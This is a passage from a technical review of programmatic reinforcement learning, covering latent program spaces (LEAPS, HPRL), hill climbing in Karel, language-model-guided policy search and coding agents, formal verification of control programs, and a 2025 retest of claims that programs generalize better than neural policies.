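Liu and colleagues' method, HPRL (hierarchical programmatic reinforcement learning), also uses a latent program space, but compresses the vectors from 256 numbers to 64. A neural network called the meta-policy takes the state of the grid as input and outputs a vector. The decoder turns the vector into a program of at most 40 tokens, and the robot runs the program until it ends or reaches 100 actions. The meta-policy then takes the new state of the grid and outputs the next vector. The episode ends after five programs, which together can have up to 200 tokens.

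HPRL gives each program in the chain its own reward, so it can credit the parts that worked. LEAPS uses only the total reward, so it can't distinguish a program that starts well and ends badly from a mediocre one. HPRL learned faster with separate rewards than with a single reward at the end of the chain.

Liu and colleagues tested how well LEAPS and HPRL could reproduce the behavior of programs of different lengths. On 25-token programs, LEAPS scored 0.59 and HPRL 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. On 100-token programs, LEAPS scored 0.13 and HPRL 0.26, so HPRL did better on long programs but still matched their behavior poorly.

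HPRL earned the maximum return in all six original Karel tasks. Part of the improvement came from better training data. Liu and colleagues generated a million random programs and filtered out unhelpful ones, such as those that turn left and then immediately right. Trained on this data, LEAPS improved from 0.45 to 0.82 in Harvester.

HPRL's policy is also only partly readable, because the meta-policy that chooses its programs is a neural network. The network sees the grid, so it can choose different programs for different grids. The joined program therefore describes only what HPRL did in one episode.

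Since HPRL had solved the original tasks, Liu and colleagues designed four harder ones, all on 8 × 8 grids:

| Task | Goal | Return |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Pick up a marker in the left room, which opens a door, then put a marker on the marked cell in the right room | 0.5 for each half |
| OneStroke | Visit every cell once; visited cells become walls, and hitting a wall ends the episode | Share of cells visited |
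| Seeder | Put one marker in every cell; a second marker in the same cell ends the episode | Share of cells marked |
| Snake | Collect 20 markers, one at a time, without hitting a body that grows with each marker | Share of markers collected |

### Hill climbing on the program itself

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) had already described a way to improve a program through small edits. Its search replaces parts of the program to match a neural teacher more closely. For a pendulum, the search found a one-line formula after four rounds. By round 56, it had a 121-token program that performed only slightly better and was much harder to read.

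Carvalho and colleagues used no teacher and let the return alone guide the search. Their method is hill climbing:

1. Generate a random program from the grammar.
2. Create 250 neighbors, each by making one random change (a mutation) to the current program.
3. Run each neighbor from 16 starting states and average the returns.
4. If the best neighbor beats the current program, make it the current program and go back to step 2.
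5. Otherwise, start again from a new random program, until the search has tested a million programs. Return the best one found.

A mutation picks a random point in the syntax tree, deletes one of the branches below it and grows a new branch from the grammar. Suppose the task is Harvester, where every cell contains a marker, and the current program just walks to the wall. One possible mutation deletes the body of the loop:

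```
current    WHILE ( frontIsClear ) ( move )
delete     WHILE ( frontIsClear ) ( s )
regrow     WHILE ( frontIsClear ) ( s ; s )               s := s ; s         0.5
           WHILE ( frontIsClear ) ( a ; s )               s := a             0.2
           WHILE ( frontIsClear ) ( pickMarker ; s )      a := pickMarker    0.1
           WHILE ( frontIsClear ) ( pickMarker ; a )      s := a             0.2
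           WHILE ( frontIsClear ) ( pickMarker ; move )   a := move          0.5
```

The new program earns a higher return because it collects a marker from every cell it leaves. The numbers on the right are the probabilities of the grammar rules, which Carvalho and colleagues based on those used to generate the LEAPS training programs. Their product, one in a thousand, is the chance of generating this branch, so the search needs many neighbors. If a mutation makes the program longer than 45 tokens or too deeply nested, the search discards it and tries another mutation.

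The table shows average returns on the harder tasks. Hill climbing and the improved latent search each had 32 runs. The improved latent search is cross-entropy beam search, Carvalho and colleagues' alternative to the LEAPS search. Beam search keeps several good vectors at once instead of averaging them.

| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Improved latent search | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
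| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Hill climbing also earned the maximum return in all six original tasks, as did the improved latent search. LEAPS's low scores on tasks such as FourCorner therefore came at least partly from how it searched the latent space rather than from the space itself.

DoorKey shows the clearest difference. A program that picks up the first marker earns 0.5, and most small changes to it earn no more, so a search can easily get stuck there. The methods that use a latent space never got further on average. One of the programs that hill climbing found earns the full return:

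```
WHILE ( frontIsClear ) ( move ) ; turnLeft ; move ;
WHILE ( noMarkersPresent ) ( turnRight ; move ; move ) ;
IF ( leftIsClear ) (
    pickMarker ; move ; move ;
    WHILE ( noMarkersPresent ) ( move ; turnRight ; move ) ;
    putMarker )
```

The second loop looks for the marker that opens the door, and the third looks for the marked cell in the other room.

The LEAPS and HPRL figures come from earlier papers, and LEAPS had tested at most 64,000 programs per search. When Carvalho and colleagues ran their own version of the LEAPS search with the larger budget, the results differed only slightly from the published ones. Editing a program is also about 14 times faster than decoding a new one from a vector. The returns seem to come from the same 16 starting states that guided the search, so they show how well the search works but not how well its programs generalize.

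### Why hill climbing gets stuck less often

Carvalho and colleagues used two measures to find out why direct program search did better. The first, behavior similarity, is the share of a run that passes before two programs' actions first differ. It is essentially the behavior reward used to train LEAPS.

They took 1,000 random programs, applied up to ten mutations in a row and scored how similar the behavior was before and after. They did the same in the latent space by adding noise to vectors. The two spaces had similar scores, although the program space required no training. Very small noise gave the latent space a higher score, but partly because the decoder often returned the same program, which doesn't help a search.

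Behavior similarity therefore can't explain why one space was so much easier to search. Similar behavior among neighboring programs doesn't guarantee that a search can reach a higher return. In DoorKey, a program can have hundreds of neighbors that behave almost the same way and all stop after the first marker.

The other measure, the convergence rate, takes the return into account:

$$C(g)=\Pr\big[\text{a climb from a random start reaches a return of at least } g\big]$$

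Carvalho and colleagues estimated the chance that a climb reaches a given score by running the same hill-climbing algorithm 10,000 times per task in both the program space and the latent space. The program space was never worse and often much better. Climbs that score above 0.5 in DoorKey or Snake are rare even in the program space, and none of the 10,000 DoorKey climbs in the latent space did so. Rare successes can be enough, though, because the search can restart many times. If one climb in 200 succeeded and the search ran 400 climbs, the chance of at least one success would be 87 percent.

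The latent space does contain better DoorKey programs, but few upward paths from random starting points lead to them. Carvalho and colleagues encoded a program with a return of 0.94 as a vector, which decoded to a different program with a return of -0.5. Hill climbing from that vector reached a return of 0.72.

The algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference in convergence rate comes from the search spaces. This measurement doesn't identify which property of the grammar makes hill climbing easier.

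The result applies only to the latent spaces of LEAPS and HPRL, and the gain in Harvester from better training programs suggests that learned spaces can improve. Karel is also a small language, so a random branch has a reasonable chance of being useful. That chance would be much lower in a language with hundreds of functions. The tests didn't include the longer tasks that Lin and colleagues designed, such as one in which the robot has to keep opening passages between four rooms. Carvalho and colleagues present hill climbing as a baseline that new latent-space methods should have to beat.

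### Writing programs with a transformer

Testing a million programs is practical in Karel, where a simulated run takes very little time, but not on a real robot. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) describes a way to test far fewer. The method uses a decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded sequences of states, actions and returns. Given a desired return, the network predicts actions that went with such returns in its training data. Here the state is a partly written program and each action applies one grammar rule. The method blocks rules that don't fit, so the finished program is always grammatical.

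The transformer, trained on the 50,000 LEAPS programs, tried 28 to 63 different programs per task, while LEAPS tried 295 to 30,278. Its returns were at least as high as those of LEAPS in five of the six original tasks and lower in TopOff (0.66 against 0.80, with a maximum of 1.1).

This saving is less impressive than it looks. The comparison leaves out hill climbing, which solves all six tasks, whereas the transformer scored only 0.23 in CleanHouse. Training a decision transformer also requires the returns of its training programs. If the researchers ran all 50,000 programs in each task to measure those returns, the count omits those runs.

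### Choosing opponents in two-player games

In a game against an opponent, a program's return depends on whom it plays. The simplest way to train is iterated best response: find a program that beats the current opponent, then one that beats that program, and so on. Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing Well Your Opponents*, show how this can go wrong in a game where rangers must defend every park gate that poachers attack. With two gates, the search can go in a circle:

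```
rangers defend 2 → poachers attack 1 → rangers defend 1 → poachers attack 2 → rangers defend 2
```

It never needs to defend both gates. A single strong opponent also gives hill climbing little guidance, because a losing program's neighbors usually lose too.

Fictitious play avoids the circle by testing each candidate against all earlier opponents, but this takes many games. A third method, double oracle, keeps only the opponents used in the best mix of strategies found so far, so it can discard useful ones. Suppose the poachers have one strategy that attacks gates 1, 2 and 3 and another that attacks gates 1, 2 and 5. If no ranger program can stop the second strategy yet, double oracle may train the rangers only against that one, so they get no reward for defending gate 3.

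Local Learner, a method by Moraes and colleagues, starts with all opponents and removes the redundant ones. While searching for a new program, it records which candidates each opponent beats, then keeps a small group of opponents that together beat every candidate beaten by any opponent. If "defend 2" beats only "attack 2", while "defend 1 and 2" beats both "attack 1" and "attack 2", the method drops "defend 2". If the new program loses to a dropped opponent, the method brings that opponent back and repeats the search.

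Local Learner's programs competed in a seven-map tournament of MicroRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and train units to fight each other. They had an average win rate of 72 percent, with draws counted as half a win. Double oracle reached 67 percent, fictitious play 63 and iterated best response 46. Mayari and COAC, the human-written winners of the two latest MicroRTS competitions, reached 62 and 43 percent. Local Learner's lead over the human-written programs is statistically significant, but results against the other learning methods varied widely. Each learning method also entered only the best of eight programs.

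### Skipping programs that behave the same

Because of program aliasing, hill climbing wastes many tests on edits that don't change behavior. In *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, Moraes and Lelis (2024) generated 1,000 neighbors for each of 50 random MicroRTS programs and found that 19 percent behaved exactly like the original.

Their remedy is a library of program parts that all behave differently:

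1. Search for a good program on one map, and save every program tested along the way.
2. Break these programs into parts, one for each branch of the syntax tree.
3. Run each part in 400 recorded game states and list the actions it chooses. This list is its action signature.
4. If several parts have the same signature, keep only one.

On a new map, a mutation then usually replaces a branch of the program with a part from the library. One time in five, it generates a random branch as before, so the search can still reach every program in the language. When Moraes and Lelis used only library parts, just 1 percent of neighboring programs behaved like the original.

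With the same number of games, searches that used the library produced stronger programs on five of six maps. The exception was a map where a simple strategy already works well. Searches with the library also did better than searches that started from the best program for the first map, so a better starting point doesn't fully explain the library's advantage.

The next table gives the win rates of the resulting programs against three competition winners. RAISocketAI is a neural network, and people wrote the other two.

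| Opponent | Smallest map | Largest map | Average of six maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAC | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Mayari | 58% | 90% | 74% |
| RAISocketAI | 41% | 100% | 83% |

The averages make the synthesized programs look stronger than they are, because their opponents were prepared for only the smallest and largest of these maps. On the smallest map, the network won more often because it had learned to control individual units precisely in combat. The programs' language mainly covers larger decisions, such as which units to train, so no search in that language could find the same tactics.

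The library requires a map on which the agent has already searched. *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement by taking the library's parts from programs written by a language model.

### Pruned enumeration for game characters

Another way to avoid duplicates is to ban them in advance. Gumin, Liu and colleagues did this in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) for 14 games in which characters move freely instead of from cell to cell. All the games share a small language whose main sensor, `raydist`, measures the distance to the nearest object in a given direction. Another function, `maxDirection`, finds the direction in which some quantity is largest. The program `(go (maxDirection (raydist #0)))` therefore moves a character in the direction with the most open space.

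The search builds every possible program up to a certain size, shortest first and without random mutations, and tests those that could do something useful. The number of programs grows quickly with size. Even a toy language with one variable `x` and one function `f(E, E)` has 458,330 expressions with up to six levels, but only six if a rule bans `f` as the second argument of another `f`.

Gumin and colleagues call such rules antipatterns and wrote dozens of them by hand. Many remove exact duplicates. For instance, `(not (not A))` is the same as `A`, and turning a direction right and then left leaves it unchanged. Others exclude programs that are unlikely to help, which makes the language slightly less expressive. The usual way to find duplicates is to compare how programs behave on a fixed set of inputs. Gumin and colleagues decided against this because the situations a policy encounters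 depend on its own actions.

Each search ran for 20 minutes on a laptop processor and tested about two million programs per game on average. A program's score was its worst result across 5 to 50 random levels, so the search could reject most programs after a single level. In a game where pressing a button produces cheese, the search found a program that makes the mouse press the button many times before collecting all the cheese.

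A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, averaged 76 percent of the enumeration's score in the same time. It tested about 540 programs per game and often settled on one approach too early. In the best method, the agent wrote the outline of a program with a gap, and the enumeration filled the gap. This scored 23 percent higher than enumeration alone. A stronger model might bring the agent's score closer to the enumeration's.

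Gumin and colleagues also trained neural networks with PPO for 100 million simulation frames per game, which took 140 minutes on average. The combined method did better than the networks in 10 of the 14 games and tied in one, but the networks had a higher average score, mainly because of two games in which they learned to press a button or hit a target very rapidly. In Dodgeball, the networks scored nothing, probably because an agent has to pick up a ball, throw it and hit a moving target before it earns any reward. The scoring favored the programs, though, because the search for programs directly maximized the worst result across levels and PPO did not.

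The language contains only one number, 2.5, which keeps the enumeration manageable. A program can double or multiply it but can't tune a threshold to a particular game, so the language couldn't express controllers like those in the 2018 racing programs, which depended on finely adjusted constants.

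## From 2024: language models that write policies

Hill climbing in Karel starts from a random program and can discover that markers matter only through the return. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and code, can instead write a plausible program from a description of the task before any program has been run.

The language model supplies a prior, which is a probability distribution over programs that doesn't depend on any reward. The Karel grammar with its rule probabilities is also a prior, but it is the same for every task. If each attempt produces a correct program with probability $p$, a search takes $1/p$ attempts on average. Random sampling from the grammar produces the small marker program from the first section about seven times in a million, so finding it takes about 140,000 attempts, compared with ten for a model that writes a correct program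 one time in ten.

### LLM-GS: a better starting point for hill climbing

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, used such a prior to speed up the search for Karel programs. (This is a different Liu from the one who developed HPRL.) Their method, LLM-GS, works as follows:

1. Describe Karel and the task to GPT-4, and ask it for short programs.
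2. Run each program from 32 starting states and average the returns.
3. If a program earns the maximum return, stop. Otherwise, sort the programs by return.
4. Start hill climbing from the best program. When the climb gets stuck, start again from the next program on the list, until a program earns the maximum or the search has tested a million programs.

The description has a general part and a task part. The general part lists the five actions and five perceptions and bans anything that Karel lacks, such as variables. The task part, which someone who can't program could write, gives the task's name, the map, the robot's starting position, the goal and how the return is calculated. For DoorKey, it explains that picking up the marker in the left room opens a door, but it doesn't explain how to search a room.

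GPT-4 was probably trained on far more Python than Karel, which uses a different kind of bracket for each type of statement. Liu and colleagues therefore prompt it to write each program in Python first and then in Karel. A simple converter translates the Python version into Karel, and the model's own Karel version serves as a backup. Other rules fix common errors, such as a missing bracket. Averaged over ten tasks, 90 percent of the programs were usable with this approach, compared with 80 percent for Python alone and 73 percent for Karel alone.

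One of GPT-4's programs for DoorKey consists mainly of two identical loops. In each, the robot walks forward until it reaches a marker, turning left whenever a wall blocks its way. It picks up the marker after the first loop and puts one down after the second.

The robot mostly follows the walls, so it can miss a marker in the middle of a room. But the program already has the two stages that the task requires, so the search only has to improve how the robot moves.

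### A neighborhood that grows

Plain hill climbing tests up to 250 neighbors of the current program at each step. A good starting program may need only a small repair, so LLM-GS begins with 32 neighbors and increases the number if the search takes longer. After $n$ of at most $N$ programs, the number of neighbors $k$ is

$$\log_2 k=(1-r)\log_2 32+r\log_2 2048$$

$$r=\frac12\left[1+\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\left(\frac{2\log n}{\log N}-1\right)\right)\right]$$

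where $r$ rises from 0 to 1. With $N$ equal to one million, the neighborhood has about 91 programs after 100 tests, 256 after 1,000, 724 after 10,000 and 1,550 after 100,000.

Liu and colleagues tried eight versions of the formula, some with straight lines in place of the sine or the logarithms, and found no significant differences. The best fixed size depended on the task (32 neighbors in CleanHouse and 2,048 in DoorKey), while the growing neighborhood did well in both.

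### Results in Karel

The table shows the best return among GPT-4's programs before any search, averaged over eight runs. The last column shows whether LLM-GS, when its search ended, was significantly ahead of plain hill climbing that had tried the same number of programs.

| Task | Best return before search | Significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | yes |
| FourCorner | 1.00 | yes |
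| TopOff | 1.00 | yes |
| Maze | 0.98 | yes |
| Harvester | 0.95 | no |
| Seeder | 0.90 | yes |
| OneStroke | 0.83 | yes |
| DoorKey | 0.63 | yes |
| CleanHouse | 0.29 | no |
| Snake | 0.09 | yes |

Three tasks needed no search, and LLM-GS went on to solve all six of the original tasks. In DoorKey, it converged after about 500,000 programs, whereas plain hill climbing had not converged after a million. But running 500,000 programs from 32 starting states each still takes 16 million rollouts, far too many for a real robot.

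Liu and colleagues ran the same search from random programs to separate the effect of the language model from that of the growing neighborhood. This version did much worse, especially in DoorKey. Starting from GPT-4's programs, hill climbing on the program itself also beat searches in a latent program space.

In another experiment, GPT-4 revised its own programs for DoorKey, replacing hill climbing. Over five rounds of 32 programs each, it received the earlier programs, their returns or a record of a failed run. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. In one example, a program's return rose from 0.50 to 0.64 when GPT-4 received a record of the robot's moves, and to 0.81 when the record also showed which line of code was running. With newer models, revision has become the main method of search.

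### Code to Control: revising a program after each game

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, let the model write ordinary Python, without converting it to a smaller language. For games with a few possible actions, their method works as follows:

1. Give the model a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and velocities, along with the possible actions. It receives no rules and no demonstration.
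2. The model writes a function that takes the current state and returns an action.
3. Play one episode with this program, and record the states, actions and rewards.
4. Show the model its program, the score and the record, and ask for a revision. Return to step 3 until 20 episodes are over, then keep the program with the highest score.

In Pong, an early program moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and scored -8. The record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late, and the model's next version scored 18:

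```
predicted = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if   player.y < predicted - 4:  return "down"
elif player.y > predicted + 4:  return "up"
else:                           return "noop"
```

Heights are measured from the top of the screen, and `ball.dy` is the ball's vertical speed, so the paddle now moves toward where the ball will be in five time steps. VIPER, whose trees can't compare two quantities directly, needed 127 nodes to score 20 in Pong, though in a somewhat different setup.

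Many revisions make a program worse. Across 360 episodes in six Atari games, 72 percent of episodes scored below the best earlier program in the same run, although none of the programs crashed. The best program typically appeared in the fifth episode, so keeping it matters more than revising further.

Ahmed and colleagues compared their programs with PPO. The programs scored higher in all six games when PPO had 100,000 steps of experience. When PPO had 20 million steps, the programs still scored higher in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby but lower in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. These scores are from the best single episode in each run, which favors programs whose results vary a lot.

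The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, processed only 487,000 tokens for all six games, and the Pong program took seven calls to the model and about 25,000 game steps. The finished program chooses an action in 11 microseconds, compared with 77 for the PPO network and more than a second when a language model chooses each action.

### Tuning the numbers separately

In the Atari games, the language model picks constants such as the 5 in the Pong program. A simulated robot needs a precise force for every joint at every moment, so Ahmed and colleagues divide the work. The model, here Claude Opus 4.8, writes a function $\phi$ that calculates useful quantities from the observation $o$ and the time $t$, and a search finds the matrix of weights $W$ that turns them into forces:

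$$\pi(o,t)=\text{clip}\big(W\,\hat\phi(o,t),\,a_{\min},\,a_{\max}\big)$$

The hat means all the quantities are rescaled to a similar size, and clipping keeps each force within the allowed range. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the model generated 14 quantities, including the body's tilt, its forward speed and a wave that could set the rhythm of the legs. The robot has six joints, so the search has to find 14 × 6 = 84 weights.

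The method uses augmented random search, which needs no gradient. The search makes small random changes to all the weights, runs the robot with the changes added and then subtracted, and shifts the weights in the direction that gave the better result. The language model writes six functions per task without feedback on how earlier ones performed, and the method keeps the best of the fitted controllers.

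In nine of ten robot tasks, the programs beat two methods that learn a model of the environment as code and plan with it. The table compares five of the programs with a planner that had access to the true simulator.

| Task | Return, Code to Control | Return, planner with true simulator | Distance moved by Code to Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 893 | 212.6 m |
| Swimmer | 321 | 318 | 12.8 m |
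| Hopper | 1,155 | 229 | 1.5 m |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 335 | 3.1 m |
| Humanoid | 473 | 1,861 | -0.4 m |

Only HalfCheetah and Swimmer travel far. The other three robots earn a reward for every step they stay upright, so they can get a high return while barely moving. The robot experiments also don't include a comparison with PPO, so they don't show that the method matches neural reinforcement learning at locomotion.

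Separating a program's structure from its numeric constants helps when conditions change. Ahmed and colleagues had the model write programs for Flappy Bird, in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes, and then changed the game in eight ways. The programs still kept the bird alive for the full 20,000 steps with stronger gravity, added drag or narrower gaps. Where a program failed, retuning its constants often restored full survival without another call to the model. Retuning was not enough when gravity pulled upward, because the program then needed different rules.

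### Evolving programs with a language model

Another approach keeps a population of programs, as Koza's genetic programming did, but a language model writes new variants of good programs instead of random branches being swapped between them. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also has the model analyze how each policy behaves, and reports performance comparable to PPO's. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), the evolved programs earned a lower average reward than neural networks but did better on safety-related measures.

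Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between improving one program and starting over. Their programs control the rolling of hot steel by setting, at each pass, how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed three strategies in words, chose one and wrote it as code, then received a detailed breakdown of the rewards.

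The best program averaged 55.5 points, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller, but only one of 52 runs produced it. Half the runs produced their best program within four rounds. Runs of 10 to 20 rounds made the best use of the budget, because a single round leaves no time for improvement and very long runs mostly repeat familiar ideas.

### Coding agents in games and robot control

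Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run programs, inspect the results and write their own analysis tools. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) used Codex with GPT-5.4 to write game policies without training a neural network. In Breakout, an early program scored 387 because the ball got stuck in a loop that hit no more bricks. Codex found the loop in a recording and added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim after a long period without reward. After further changes, the program reached the maximum score of 864.

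For two simulated robots, Codex wrote programs that combine a rhythmic gait with short-term planning. The four-legged Ant averaged about 6,000 points and HalfCheetah 11,837. Weng places these scores in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results. The HalfCheetah score is about three times that of Code to Control. But at every step, the Ant program tries dozens of possible movements in a copy of the physics simulator, so it needs an accurate model and is no longer a simple rule that maps observations to actions.

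Weng also ran Codex on 57 Atari games without human help. On a scale where 1 is human performance, its programs that used screen images had a median score of 0.81 after about ten million steps, compared with 0.88 and 0.92 for two versions of PPO. At one million steps, the programs were clearly ahead. The comparison counts game steps but not the computation Codex used to read logs and write code.

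Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long sequence of correct moves before any reward, was much harder. The best run scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 longer moves, with almost no reaction to the screen.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, compared seven models with 1,920 archived human programs from a university competition. Each model could play selected opponents and test its program up to 16 times against all the human programs for a game. Claude Opus 5.5 finished first in six of the 12 games, including five of the six with the shortest rules but only one of the six with the longest. No model finished first in the other six games. Newer models may do better. The models were ranked against the same opponents they had practiced against, so some programs may be fitted to those opponents.

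The logs show both progress and setbacks. In Dorado, a game about mining gold and training heroes, GLM-5.3 rose from rank 41 to rank 2. Upgrading only two heroes moved it from rank 14 to rank 3. Other ideas dropped it to ranks 43 and 46, and it then returned to its best version.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, let Codex with GPT-6 Astra read the environment's source code, including the rules for states and rewards. The policies it wrote matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning in a range of games and control tasks with much less experience. Programs written with access to the source code also had an advantage over those written without it. This approach suits simulators and games, but a robot working in a real kitchen has no source code for its environment.

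Two other results extend the range of tasks. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tests programs with partners written independently in other sessions, so private conventions don't help. The programs coordinated better than earlier methods in all three configurations of the main comparison. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes programs that process screenshots themselves and choose an action every 200 milliseconds, while the language model revises the code only between runs. Code to Control instead needs other software to extract a list of objects from the image.

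### From a small grammar to Python

The Karel experiments limit programs to about 45 tokens and four levels of nesting. Python has no such limits, so a model that keeps adding rules can produce a large program. Python also has variables, so the Breakout program can count the steps since its last reward, which a Karel program can't do. A Python program can also process images, call a simulator or use any formula the model has learned, and no designer has to guess in advance which operations a task will need.

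A small language can rule out good policies by accident. In one of Gumin and colleagues' games, a neural network scored 157 by pressing a button very rapidly. Their best program scored 24, partly because the language doesn't let a character press the button as often.

Some small languages allow programs that never finish. Decision trees and the NDPS racing programs always return an action, because they have no open-ended loops. Karel has `WHILE`, so a robot can get stuck in a loop without acting. Python programs can also crash, for example by dividing by zero. Code to Control handles crashes by taking a default action, which keeps the game going but may not be safe on a physical machine.

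Some Python programs can still be proved safe in specific respects. Siboni and colleagues translated their 174 steel-rolling programs into formulas for the solver Z3, which proved that none of them ever makes the slab too thin, exceeds the allowed reduction or requests a negative one. The full check took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. The proofs apply only when a program finishes normally, and they cover its commands but not the resulting forces. In 81 test scenarios, the best program exceeded the equipment's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written controller.

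Other properties were harder to prove, such as that a program never makes a smaller reduction just because the slab is thicker. The translator couldn't handle the lists of allowed actions that all the programs use, so the researchers relied on random tests, which found violations in 13 programs. Because of an error in an earlier version of the translator, Z3 had reported the property as proved for 63 programs, including the best one, which violates it in a case that the random tests also missed. Such errors become more likely when a verifier has to handle more of a language.

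The best program also failed in 5 of 42 unfamiliar scenarios, despite its safety proofs. In one, the slab was still 3.400015 mm too thick, and a single pass could reduce it by at most 3.4 mm. The program therefore skipped its finishing step and requested a pass of 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignored because it was under 1 mm. The slab stayed the same, so the program repeated the request until the episode ended.

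A program needs only a comparison and a formula to fail this way, so one written in a small grammar could have failed too. Siboni and colleagues note that a one-line requirement to make progress would have exposed the failure. They also suggest using simulation to choose the best of several programs before each job. Four programs selected from another set of runs together reached the target in all 42 scenarios.

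### Could the solutions come from memory?

The Karel tasks have appeared in papers since 2021, some with solutions. If GPT-4 had memorized them, its good starting programs would be little evidence of how well it would do on new tasks. Liu and colleagues tested for memorization in three ways.

First, they compared dates. GPT-4's training data ended in December 2023, and they could find no optimal programs published before 2024 for the four harder tasks. This check doesn't cover the six original tasks.

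They then gave GPT-4 the titles of the LEAPS and HPRL papers and asked it to list the tasks. Of the tasks it listed, only "Maze Solving" resembled a real one. This is weak evidence, since a model may be able to reproduce a program without being able to identify the paper it came from. Karel has also been a teaching language for decades, so the training data probably include similar classroom exercises.

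The most convincing test for memorization used two new tasks. In PathFollow, the robot collects markers along a jagged line. In WallAvoider, it puts one marker in every cell that doesn't touch a wall. LLM-GS again found better programs than plain hill climbing while testing fewer of them, so it doesn't depend on having seen the exact task. GPT-4's return of only 0.29 in CleanHouse, one of the original tasks, is also evidence against simple copying. In StairClimber, FourCorner and TopOff, GPT-4's first programs were already perfect, so those results can't show whether it remembered the solutions or reasoned them out.

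The same question applies to Atari, whose games people have discussed online for decades. Weng's instructions included the name of each game, and the object names in Code to Control make Pong easy to recognize. A model trained on text about Breakout has an advantage over a network that starts from random weights, even if that text included no program for the game. The small number of game steps it needs therefore doesn't show how quickly it would learn an unfamiliar task. The Flappy Bird experiment tests this only partly, because it changes the physics of a familiar game.

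Gumin and colleagues' 14 games come closer to a fair test because both the games and the language were new, although the games use familiar ideas such as chasing and hiding. On these games, Codex alone did worse than enumeration without a language model.

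## 2025: the claim of better generalization retested

In early experiments, programs kept working in new situations where neural policies failed. Racing programs finished unseen tracks on which neural networks crashed. Two of the Karel programs from Trivedi and colleagues did as well on 100 by 100 grids as on small ones. State machines from Inala and colleagues got cars out of tighter parking spaces than those in training.

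In 2025, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri, Zilles and Lelis retested all three claims. They changed the training of the networks to see whether neural policies could transfer too. Lelis had also worked on the hill-climbing study in Karel, so the challenge came from within the field. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the 2026 revision of their paper, attribute much of the programs' apparent advantage to uncontrolled differences between the experiments. (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution".)

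### Racing with half the reward for speed

In the TORCS racing simulator, Rajabpour and colleagues added a factor $\beta$ to the part of the reward that pays for speed along the track:

$$r=\beta V\cos\theta-|V\sin\theta|-V|d|$$

As before, $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the center line, with the track's edges at 1 and -1. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the original reward. They trained new networks with $\beta=0.5$.

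A car driving parallel to the center line receives a reward of $V(\beta-|d|)$ per step. With the original reward, driving faster increases the reward anywhere on the track. With $\beta=0.5$, it does so only in the middle half, and a car farther out loses more the faster it goes. It also takes less sliding to cancel the reward. On the center line, the original reward fell to zero when the car pointed 45 degrees away from the track's direction, and the new one does so at about 27 degrees. A driver that overshoots a bend is penalized for its speed much sooner, and the new networks learned to drive more slowly.

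They had the same 29 sensors and the same training algorithm, DDPG, as the networks of 2018.

| Training track | Networks trained | Learned to complete laps | Of these, finished the unseen tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 30 | 13 | 76% on CG Track 2, 69% on E-Road |
| Aalborg | 15 | 4 | 100% on Alpine 2 and on Ruudskogen |

The percentages in the first row correspond to ten and nine networks. A more cautious reward therefore makes transfer possible without changing the form of the policy. The Aalborg result is less certain because it depends on only four networks. If each had an even chance of finishing a new track, all four would still finish one time in 16.

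Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the original crashes to how well the networks had optimized their reward. A network that can take every bend of its training track at high speed never learns to slow down, so it crashes when a new track has sharper bends. The programs drove slowly because neither their language nor their search produced anything faster. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that NDPS and PROPEL programs would stop transferring to new tracks if those methods found faster programs. PROPEL's 2019 results are consistent with this, since its trees were faster than its programs but handled half as many new tracks. But the trees also differ from the programs in form, so speed may not be the only reason.

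More than half of the new networks never learned to complete a lap of their training track. In the PROPEL study, which used the original reward, 19 of 25 networks finished G-Track (another name for CG-Speedway-1) and 15 of 25 finished Aalborg. The cautious reward may make learning harder, although the two studies may also differ in other settings.

A designer can see on the training track that a network has not learned to drive, discard it and train another, so these failures mainly waste computing time. But they should count when measuring how reliable the whole method is. Of all 30 networks trained on the easier track, only 30 percent could finish E-Road. PROPEL's programs did so in more than half of their runs, though they had started from a hand-written controller that never crashed.

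### Karel with a memory of one action

Rajabpour and colleagues used a simpler network for Karel than those in the original experiments. It had no internal memory, and its inputs were the perceptions available to a Karel program and the robot's last action.

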